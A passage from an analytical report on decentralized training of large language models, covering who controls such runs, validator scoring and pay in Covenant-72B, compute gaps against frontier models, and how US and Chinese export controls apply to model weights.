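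Nous Research also approved its participants. In *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, it asked people who wanted to join to write to the company. Nous called this first stage a "permissioned testnet" and said the network would move towards full decentralization later.

Pluralis let strangers join the run but supplied most of the computing itself. On May 19, 2026, five days after the start, the public dashboard that Avraham and colleagues kept for the run showed that Pluralis operated 92% of the computing capacity and outside contributors 8%. The run would have ended if Pluralis had withdrawn that day, though the balance may have shifted over the remaining five weeks.

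Covenant-72B had no such gatekeeper, but each participant needed eight B200 chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, estimates that renting them cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026, or some $36,000 for a month of continuous work, and calls the run permissionless "in the protocol sense but emphatically not in the participation sense". Cruz has an interest in this criticism, having worked on a rival network that divides the model between cheaper machines, but the hardware requirement comes from Covenant AI itself.

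Accounts of Covenant-72B mention both "about 20 peers" and "over 70 contributors". The first number is the limit on how many peers' updates the run would use in one round. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round and the validator used 16.9 of them. The second number covers the whole run. Peers came and went, and updates from at least 70 different identities entered the model.

*Covenant-72B* treats 70 as the minimum number of participants because a Bittensor identity can change owners. However, one owner can also register several identities, so there could be fewer than 70 separate people or companies.

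### How Covenant's validator chooses

If anyone can join, some participants will send useless or harmful updates, or copy other people's work to get paid. Covenant AI deals with this using Gauntlet, the scoring system that Lidin and colleagues tested on their smaller model.

In each round, participants train on their own computers and must upload their updates during a short window at the end. The validator first checks many of the updates in ways that take little compute. It looks at whether each update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the participant's weights with its own to see whether their copies of the model still match. In the smaller run, each failure multiplied part of the participant's score by 0.75, so three failures in a row cut that part to 42% of its earlier value.

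The main test measures whether an update improves the model. The validator takes a sample of text and calculates the model's error, L, before and after applying a scaled-down version of the update:

LossScore = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

θ and Δ are again the weights and the participant's update, and β is a small scaling factor. If the error falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. A harmful update raises the error and gets a negative score. These calculations take a lot of computing, so in the smaller run the validator tested only five participants per round. Scores also vary a lot between rounds, so Gauntlet uses them only to rank the participants it tested together, then updates each participant's running rating from those rankings, as in chess.

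To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of the text. An honest update should reduce the error on that portion more than on text chosen at random. A copied update came from training on someone else's portion, so it should show no such advantage on the copier's. Gauntlet keeps a running tally, μ, of which reduction was larger, and multiplies it by the rating to get the final score. The tally rises above zero for an honest participant but stays near zero for a copier, which lowers the copier's score.

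The scores also decide the pay. The formula in the smaller run was:

share of pay = (score − lowest score)² / (sum of the same quantity for all participants)

If three participants score 10, 6 and 2, subtracting the lowest score leaves 8, 4 and 0, and squaring gives 64, 16 and 0. The first participant gets 80% of the pay, the second 20% and the third nothing. Squaring rewards an owner of ten chips for running them as one strong participant instead of registering ten weak ones.

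The highest scorers' updates enter the model with equal weight (15 updates per round in the smaller run). The software scales each update to a similar size so that none can dominate. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks could still get through, including a single bad update from a participant whose score has not yet fallen.

Bittensor lets several validators score the same participants and combines their results to set the participants' pay. But in the smaller run, the validator with the most stake (coins put up as a guarantee of honest work) supplied the list of chosen participants and the saved copies of the model for newcomers. Lidin and colleagues say later versions could share out these jobs. *Covenant-72B* still describes one validator choosing the participants and announcing the choice to the network.

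Participants run their own software, so they could ignore that validator. But a participant who combines a different set of updates ends up with a different model, fails the matching check and loses pay. Lidin and colleagues write that this "allows the system to easily propagate various control mechanisms".

### Where the files pass

Covenant-72B's peers exchanged updates through online storage owned by Cloudflare, a US internet company. Each peer opened its own account and published what others needed to read its files, so peers never had to connect directly. Participants therefore did not have to configure firewalls, and the storage gave every file a reliable timestamp.

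Using Cloudflare's storage also left the run dependent on one company that had no part in training the model. Lidin and colleagues list this as a disadvantage because the service could break down, but Cloudflare could also have closed the accounts. The system uses a common storage format, so the participants could probably have moved to another provider after a delay.

INTELLECT-1's nodes exchanged updates directly over a private network that Prime Intellect set up using Tailscale, a commercial service. Each node had to send a signal every two seconds to a central record of active nodes, and the software dropped any node that sent no signal for six seconds.

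In Pluralis-8B, the activations went through trainers, the programs that send out work. The dashboard showed that Pluralis operated every trainer, so the company could have halted the run by switching them off.

Consilience depended least on any one host. About 90% of connections on Psyche run directly between nodes, and relays carry the rest. A program on the Solana blockchain keeps the list of participants, assigns the data and moves the run from one phase to the next. Newcomers can download the model from Hugging Face or from other nodes. But Nous Research still chose who could join, and the system for admitting strangers safely was unfinished. The company planned to have nodes repeat one another's work and compare the results, but nodes that do the work correctly still get slightly different results, and the company called a practical version of the check "still an open problem".

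### Pay and the Bittensor dispute

INTELLECT-1's contributors were sponsors who donated computing power. Prime Intellect said it still had to build payment schemes. Covenant AI instead relied on Bittensor's coins to keep expensive machines in its run, so anyone who could influence the flow of coins had some power over training.

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of the network, of controlling it while claiming not to. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that changes to Bittensor's software go through three people who hold the keys jointly. Dare alleged that Steeves in effect controlled this group and made changes without consulting anyone. Covenant AI ran its training on subnets, sections of Bittensor with their own projects and pay. Dare said that Steeves had suspended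 the coins flowing to them, taken away the team's power to moderate its own discussion channels, retired its infrastructure and timed coin sales to put pressure on the company. Steeves had earlier co-written the paper about Gauntlet with Lidin and others.

Steeves denied this the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes Steeves as writing, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions", meaning the flow of new coins. Steeves had sold some of the coins tied to Covenant AI's three subnets because the subnets were not running and were set to destroy nearly all the coins they would have paid out. The sales came to less than 1% of what Steeves had invested in Dare's teams, and Steeves said they changed the flow of coins only as any holder's sales would. Steeves also admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts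 that Steeves described as honest criticism, and did not know what the complaint about infrastructure referred to.

Both accounts say that Steeves sold coins and that the flow of coins to Covenant AI's subnets changed. They disagree about whether Steeves had any special power or acted as an ordinary, if prominent, investor. Even in Steeves's version, a large holder can reduce a project's income without anyone's permission. Steeves did not answer the broader accusation about control of the three-person group, so the network's claim that no one is in charge is hard to accept on present evidence.

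The dispute is weaker evidence about the training of Covenant-72B, which was already finished. Nobody alleged that Steeves had altered the model or chosen its contributors. Covenant AI's departure also showed how important the company was, since it took its training work with it. Steeves predicted that the episode would produce the first subnets to "run headless", without a controlling owner. Such subnets would come much closer to the premise than anything Bittensor had at the time.

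### Stopping a run and publishing its weights

Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the network's training runs as coordinated by programs on a blockchain "with no human intermediary". The programs could carry out a run's rules without human help, but people at Nous Research decided which runs were worth doing. The same announcement describes Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, as a successful proof of the method, and outlines the company's move to a series of smaller experiments and a new version of its Hermes chat model. The PsycheFoundation account on Hugging Face, which holds Consilience, lists the model's last update in August. The later entries are test models with 4 billion weights.

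Organizers also had the means to recover a failing run. When INTELLECT-1 lost 4 of its 12 nodes at once, training became unstable, and Prime Intellect restarted from a saved checkpoint.

In principle, participants could continue a run after its organizer quits or is ordered to stop. In INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B, every node held a full copy of the model, and Prime Intellect and Nous Research had published their software. The remaining participants would need to agree on which copy to continue from and who would choose the updates, and they would need a reason to keep paying for the machines. For Covenant-72B, that would mean replacing both the validator and the coins. This looks difficult but possible for a small group whose members already know one another. It would be harder for Pluralis's volunteers, because each held only one part of the model.

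Publishing a model's weights takes less cooperation than training it. Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1 with its intermediate checkpoints and training data, and Covenant AI released its model under an open licence, but any full participant in either run could have posted a copy first. On Psyche, selected nodes upload the model to Hugging Face after each stage of training so that newcomers can download it. An order against the final release would therefore come too late to keep the earlier versions private.

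The organizers have the most control over a run while training continues. A government that stopped the company during training could probably keep the model from improving further, but not stop existing copies from spreading.

### What the organizers did next

Not all the companies have moved towards less control. Prime Intellect organized the first 10-billion-weight training run over the internet, but after the decentralized reinforcement-learning run described in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), it returned to centralized training for the larger *INTELLECT-3* (2025). It evidently did not think decentralized training was the best choice for its most ambitious model.

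Nous Research continued to use Psyche. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that a model trained on 24 nodes scored better on a set of tests than a version trained in the usual way. The run fine-tuned an existing model, which requires much less computing than training one from scratch.

Pluralis has been removing some of the central parts of its training system. In September 2026 it trained Pluralis-13B, a 13-billion-weight model, to test a design in which nodes send activations directly to one another instead of through the trainers. The run used 62.4 billion tokens, about an eighth as many as Pluralis-8B. Pluralis also invites outsiders to apply to help plan future runs, though the company chooses among the applicants.

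The largest recent model is Orion-100B, from Macrocosmos, another company that builds on Bittensor. It has 100 billion weights, divided into 16 parts with three copies of each. Cruz reports that 48 chips in five US data centres trained it for about two days on 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B processed, before the company stopped the run because of the cost. Macrocosmos had rented the chips from several providers, so the training was distributed but one organization directed it.

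Cruz lists permissionless participation as a later step. Macrocosmos had tried it in June 2025 with a 15-billion-weight model split into five parts, but the system failed almost at once under overload and deliberate attacks. The company went back to a model a tenth that size and ran more than 700 controlled experiments before trying large models again.

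## Whether decentralized runs can reach frontier scale

Macrocosmos stopped training Orion-100B after two days because of the cost. Cost is also the biggest obstacle to reaching a scale that matters in a run with no single party in charge. The training methods already work over ordinary connections, so the outcome depends mostly on how many chips a network can gather and how long it can keep them. The number of chips it needs depends on its aim, which might be to match the strongest models of the day, cross the size at which a law begins to apply, or beat the best model anyone can already download.

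### The gap in late 2026

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, assuming six operations per weight per token. Pluralis and Macrocosmos have since run smaller projects.

| Training run or legal threshold | FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10²² | one-eighth |
| Consilience, at 1.2 trillion tokens (2025) | 2.9 × 10²³ | three-fifths |
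| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Marin 535B, one organization (2026, planned total) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 times |
| DeepSeek-V3, one company (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 times |
| Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 10²⁵ | 21 times |
| Threshold in California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 210 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 times |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10²⁷ | 2,000 times |

Marin and DeepSeek-V3 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The formula counts only the active weights, 23 billion of Marin's 535 billion and 37 billion of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion.

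Developers of the largest closed models rarely publish their training compute, so the totals are estimates. Epoch AI identifies models above 10²⁵ FLOP partly by looking for those that score at least as well on tests as the weakest models known to have used that much, such as the original GPT-4. In July 2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has since passed it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats a New York Times count of nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations for GPT-6 Astra. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. Covenant-72B used at most about 160 chips at a time.

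Some of the strongest models need less computing power. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) adds that this total includes the reinforcement learning after pretraining, and calls it bad news for international agreements that rely on tracking computing power. Vladimir Nesov guesses in a reply that the most capable Claude models used more. Nesov thinks a model as strong as Claude Fable 5.0 would take about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the better methods developers found in 2026.

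The largest decentralized run is between 200 and 2,000 times smaller than the runs behind the strongest models. The lower figure is for a network that knows Anthropic's methods, which the company has not published. A network relying on public methods would need more computation to reach the same result.

Better methods also make FLOP a poorer measure of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses basing limits on AI development on pretraining loss (the error in predicting text), after OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies adopt common limits of that kind. Loss would also be a fairer measure of a decentralized run, since some of the network's FLOP only makes up for its poor connections.

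Decentralized runs are closer to the legal thresholds than to frontier scale. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. SB 53, a California law from 2025, sets transparency rules for developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither law forbids publishing weights. A decentralized run below 10²⁵ FLOP would avoid both sets of duties, and every such run so far has stayed below that level.

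### How fast the gap might close

The thousand-fold gap that Epoch AI reported at the end of 2025 came from comparing INTELLECT-1, Consilience and a model by Pluralis with Grok 4. The largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about 5-fold. If both rates continue, the gap shrinks by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year:

years to catch up = ln(gap) / ln(decentralized growth ÷ frontier growth)

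A gap of exactly 1,000 gives 5.0 years. Epoch AI's answer was five and a half, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000.

That answer depends heavily on the growth rate, which is uncertain. A 600,000-fold rise is 20-fold a year if it took four and a half years, but only 14-fold a year if it took five. The record has also grown much more slowly since then, as Covenant-72B used only 1.7 times as much computation as Consilience. If the record grew 20-fold a year, it would reach about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2026.

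Starting from Covenant-72B in December 2026, with the frontier at 10²⁷ FLOP and still growing 5-fold a year, the times are:

| Yearly growth of the largest decentralized run | Reaches 10²⁵ FLOP | Reaches 10²⁶ FLOP | Catches the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 1.0 years | 1.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | 11 years |
| 5-fold | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | never |
| 2-fold | 4.4 years | 7.7 years | never |

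Even at the old growth rate, catching up would take five and a half years, the same as a year earlier. The time needed to pass a fixed threshold depends much less on the growth rate. A network that grew only as fast as the big companies would still pass the EU's threshold in about two years.

No network can grow 20-fold a year for long without running out of machines or money. Epoch AI estimated two possible ceilings. One is based on Folding@home, a medical research project that simulates how proteins move using volunteers' computers. It peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. Over 100 days, that would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 or Llama 3. However, the peak came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people had an unusually strong reason to help, and training would probably use the same machines less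 efficiently because they would have to exchange updates.

Bitcoin is a more generous comparison. Epoch AI valued the network's hardware at about $30 billion, based on the network's speed and the equipment costs that IREN, a mining company, reported to its investors. The same money would buy an AI data centre drawing about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin machines can't train models, so their owners would have to spend that much again on new hardware, but the estimate shows how much people have been willing to invest in a decentralized network that pays them.

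From these two cases, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that fast growth could last another three to six years. At 20-fold a year, though, even a 5,000-fold increase takes only 2.8 years. If the largest run reached Bitcoin's ceiling 2.9 years from now, the frontier, still growing 5-fold a year, would be at about 10²⁹ FLOP, some 35 times higher. On these assumptions, a network could catch up only if the frontier slowed, which is possible, since GPT-6 Astra used only about twice as much computation as Grok 4 despite coming out more than a year later.

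### What extra replicas cost

To argue that frontier training over the internet is feasible, Epoch AI starts from INTELLECT-1, a run that exchanged updates every 100 steps at 8 bits per entry. Halving the bits and sending only a quarter of the entries would cut the traffic 8-fold, allowing a model 8 times as large. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so the computation would rise 64-fold. Overlapping the exchanges with computing might double the model size again, which would increase the computation another 4-fold. These steps would bring INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold but far below the frontier. Epoch AI's confidence that decentralized runs can close the remaining gap depends on methods that nobody has yet combined at that scale.

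Covenant-72B supports the earlier steps. Its nodes sent about 36 times less data per weight in each exchange than INTELLECT-1's. They exchanged data three times as often, but still sent about 11 times less per weight overall.

However, DiLoCo loses quality as the number of replicas grows. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) at Google trained models of nine sizes with one to eight replicas, which synchronized every 30 steps. They trained each model on 20 tokens of text per weight and tuned the settings separately for all but the two largest. The table gives the change in loss compared with data-parallel training, so a positive number is worse.

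| Weights | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Making up a 1% difference in loss takes a large increase in computation. Epoch AI estimated from these results that going from one node to eight is like losing a third of the computation, so a run needs 1.5 times as much to compensate. It then assumed that every further 8-fold increase in nodes multiplies the computation needed by 1.5 again. Since 10,000 is about 8 to the power 4.4, a run on 10,000 nodes would need 1.5 to the power 4.4, or about 6, times as much computation as on one node.

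The paper's own formula gives a somewhat higher cost. Charles and colleagues fitted the loss L to the number of weights N and the number of replicas M:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

To keep L the same as the number of replicas M grows, the model size N must grow in proportion to M^0.118, since 0.0116 ÷ 0.0985 ≈ 0.118. The training text grows in proportion to the model, so computation grows with N², or M^0.236. A run with 8 replicas therefore needs 1.6 times as much computation as a single-replica run, and one with 10,000 needs nearly 9 times as much.

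Either estimate for 10,000 replicas is a guess, because it extrapolates from 8. The penalty shrinks as models grow, at least up to a point. With eight replicas, it fell from 3.9% for the smallest model to 1.1% for the one with 2.4 billion weights. But with four replicas, it stayed between 0.2% and 0.3% from 2.4 billion to 10 billion weights, so it might never disappear.

A network can avoid much of this loss of efficiency by using fewer, larger nodes. Two replicas matched or slightly beat data-parallel training for every model of 2.4 billion weights or more. A network of 20 sites with a few hundred chips each would therefore lose much less efficiency than one of thousands of household computers, but it would be easier to find. Splitting the model between nodes, as Pluralis does, also lets many small machines take part without each holding a replica.

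### Chips, money and data

Covenant AI's published schedule makes it possible to estimate what a larger run would take. Each eight-chip node processed 192 texts of 2,048 tokens per step. Over a round of 30 steps, that came to about 11.8 million tokens, which required 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A round took 20 minutes of computing and, on average, 70 seconds of communication. That is about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each node, or 3.5 × 10²² FLOP over 100 days. At Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour, each node would cost $120,000 for the 100 days.

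| Training run in 100 days | Nodes | Chips | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 | 2,300 | $34 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,900 | 23,000 | $340 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 29,000 | 230,000 | $3.4 billion |

These figures exclude the extra computation that more replicas would need, as well as storage, staff and failed attempts. They also assume that a larger network would be as efficient as this one, but Covenant AI's design, in which every node downloads every other node's update, would not work with 290 nodes. Twenty sites with about 115 chips each would avoid that problem.

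The $145 million that the leading startups had raised by mid-2025 would pay for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP but not one of 10²⁶. Renting the computing power for 10²⁷ FLOP would cost more than Bittensor's market value in 2025. Frontier companies have far more to spend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, though that covered much more than training.

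Epoch AI's December analysis estimated the Covenant AI network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken about six days, but the schedule implies roughly 80. That would make the average speed 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, some 4,000 times slower than the data centre. Epoch AI may have used the chips' peak speed.

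The world has many more chips than a single training run needs. Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing power equals about 20 million H100 chips, and that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Even the largest data centres hold less than 2% of the world's stock, according to the December analysis. Some of the rest must be idle at any time, but a decentralized network has to persuade the owners to lend their chips or pay more than other customers would. If it pays the market price, it could usually rent the same number in one place without the trouble of training over the internet. Decentralization saves money only when owners accept less than that price, for example because their chips would otherwise be idle or because they expect the network's coins to rise in value.

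Marin, a project that began at Stanford and publishes its work as it goes, instead got the computing for its largest run from one donor. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) identifies the donor as a foundation set up by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Lori Huang. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run used 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each and would last about three months. With these 792 chips, Marin planned nearly six times as much computation as Covenant-72B received. Each chip was to do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP of useful work per second, compared with 5 × 10¹⁴ for Covenant AI's. Covenant AI's shortfall therefore came mostly from having fewer chips, not from using them less well.

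Data is a smaller problem up to 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would train a model of about 290 billion weights on 5.8 trillion tokens, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 18 trillion tokens. Covenant AI took almost all its text from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. Marin's run uses about 18 trillion tokens, including code and scientific material, and the project publishes its data recipe. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need around 58 trillion tokens. A company can cover a shortage of public text with licensed, private or machine-written material, but a network that has to give its data to strangers could not easily use licensed or private material.

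Model size would become a problem sooner. To fit 72.7 billion weights on eight chips, Covenant AI already had to move parts of the training state off the chips between phases. A model four times as large would need bigger nodes or a design that splits it across several, so fewer people could take part.

### The models anyone can already download

The most important comparison for decentralized training is with the best public model, because a weaker model adds little marginal risk. Models trained on decentralized networks are far behind it.

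In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months, whereas Covenant-72B compares well with Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights have been public since the end of 2024, was trained with about seven times as much computation as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's hypothetical run on a network the size of Folding@home would only be about as large as Llama 3, whose weights have also been public since 2024.

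The gap looks similar in test scores. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 at about 98 on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. That is about the same as a version of Alibaba's Qwen model with just 1.5 billion weights. The two used similar amounts of computation, so training over the internet did not seem to waste much of it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, though Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index between the two scores.

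Bogaart and colleagues also describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. A decentralized network would make little difference to a government's control over weights unless it added to the abilities that public models already have.

A decentralized network would have a better chance of catching up if companies stopped publishing their best models, whether by choice or by government order. The best public models would then stop improving, giving the network a fixed target. If the target took 10²⁵ FLOP to match, a network growing 5-fold a year would get there in about two years, and if it took 10²⁶, in a little over three. Better training methods would shorten both times. Controls on weights would matter most in this situation, so the many open models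 available today don't fully answer the claim. Epoch AI also expects that decentralized projects could produce larger open models than exist today, though some way behind the frontier.

### Starting from someone else's model

A decentralized network could download the best open-weight model and train it further, which needs much less computation than pretraining a new one. If the machines behind Covenant-72B had spent the same 80 days on DeepSeek-V3, they would have added about 15% to the computation DeepSeek had put into it.

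The main example is INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement-learning run by Prime Intellect that started from Alibaba's open-weight model QwQ-32B. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI considered it the largest decentralized run of its kind. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at problems, which takes more chip time than the FLOP count suggests because memory speed limits how quickly a chip can generate text. A decentralized network can therefore contribute a lot of useful work while staying well below a FLOP threshold.

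Prime Intellect reported that INTELLECT-2 improved on QwQ-32B, but only slightly on standard tests. Alibaba had already used reinforcement learning to train QwQ-32B to reason, so most of INTELLECT-2's ability came from Alibaba. The run is good evidence that hundreds of separate machines can do reinforcement learning together, but it only weakly suggests that this can improve a strong model beyond what its original developer achieved.

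Doing the same with a much larger model would also be harder. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per weight, some 20 times as much as QwQ-32B, so each new copy would take about 30 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Few volunteers have machines that could run it. The network would have to rely on nodes with data-centre hardware and fast links, or split the model between several nodes.

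A decentralized network has its best chance of surpassing published models when it trains one of them further, because it starts at their level. But a project small enough for today's networks is also small enough for one company with a few hundred chips. Spreading the work across several countries would help mainly if a government was ready to stop that company, and the result would still depend on a large developer having already published a strong model.

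## What national weight controls cover when a run crosses borders

The claim's third premise is that no state's weight control applies to a training run spread over several countries. This was largely true in practice at the end of 2026, because the United States was not enforcing any control on weights and China had only drafted one. But US export law already covers most of what the nodes in a run send one another, and a control that BIS wrote in 2025 would have applied to a large private run.

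### What counts as an export

BIS licenses exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under *Part 734*, the regulations cover every item in the United States, every item of US origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with US technology. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on its place on the Commerce Control List, its destination, its recipient and its use.

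Four definitions matter for a training run:

- An **export** is any transmission of an item out of the United States, including over the internet.
- A **reexport** is the transfer of a covered item from one foreign country to another.
- A **release** happens when a foreign person inspects controlled technology or someone exchanges it with them.
- A **deemed export** is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

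A foreign person is an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company formed outside the United States. If a visiting researcher from Singapore studies controlled technology in a California laboratory, that legally counts as the laboratory exporting the technology to Singapore.

### The 2025 control on closed weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added model weights to the control list in January 2025 under the code 4E091. It defines the item as the parameters of a model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, and a parameter as any value learned during training. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total. No decentralized run has come near that threshold.

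Sending these weights to any country required a licence. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 favoured destinations, including France, and refuse them for the rest, including Singapore. An exception let companies with headquarters in the favoured countries receive weights without a licence if they met strict security conditions. BIS said it was this strict because weights are easy to copy.

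Three kinds of weights stayed outside the control:

- Published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks.
- Published weights with some extra training, up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the original training, whichever was higher. The lower of these limits is still about 40 times the computation behind Covenant-72B, so a network could have improved a public model considerably.
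- Closed weights less capable than the best published model. A stronger open model would therefore have raised the threshold for every closed one.

The control also applied to weights trained abroad if the developer used advanced chips subject to US export rules, such as Nvidia's data-centre chips. Training the model further on other chips did not remove it from US jurisdiction. BIS also warned that a cloud provider who helped train a covered model for a customer outside the favoured countries might be aiding a violation, according to the copy of the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Yet the security conditions for data centres ended with a clause exempting "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

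Two days before the May 15, 2025 compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. The clause on foreign-trained weights was still in Part 734 in August 2026, so the government could probably have revived the control faster than it could have written a new one.

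### The directive of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. A company had told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

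The order was an "is-informed" letter, with which Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had often sent chip companies such letters about particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one that covered every foreigner. As legal grounds, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual reason for concern, but finds no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule against every country at once.

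On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. The department withdrew the directive on June 30, a week after one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn it.

The letter worked because its recipient could switch the models off. Commerce could send a similar letter to Prime Intellect or Covenant AI, but not to an anonymous contributor. The directive also did not bind foreign developers. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the next day and advertised it as available across borders.

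### Is using a hosted model an export?

Anthropic's customers sent questions to its servers and received answers, but never any weights. Commerce treated this as a release of the model itself.

BIS had taken the opposite view for years, advising companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule it added that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review also draws a comparison with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Commerce might argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, but this also takes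 a lot of work.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. However, the June letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. Under the regulations as currently written, the directive's critics have the stronger case.

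Both sides of this dispute treat weights differently from answers. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control, and according to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release. The dispute therefore matters little for a network whose participants each hold the model, but it does matter for the kind Long of Pluralis proposed, which would sell answers without letting anyone extract the full weights. Under BIS's traditional view, that network could serve foreign customers without exporting anything to them, although its foreign nodes would still hold parts of the model.

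### What pending rules would add

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to items under its jurisdiction, which would settle much of the argument about hosted models. It would add little control over a foreign node that already holds a full copy of the weights.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three other bills that would let the US government block the release of dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If that requirement covered open weights, the United States would directly control their publication, which the 2025 rule avoided. None of the three had become law by early December.

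China proposed its own controls on October 16, 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. This is nearly the opposite of the June directive, which concerned access to models that stayed on the company's servers.

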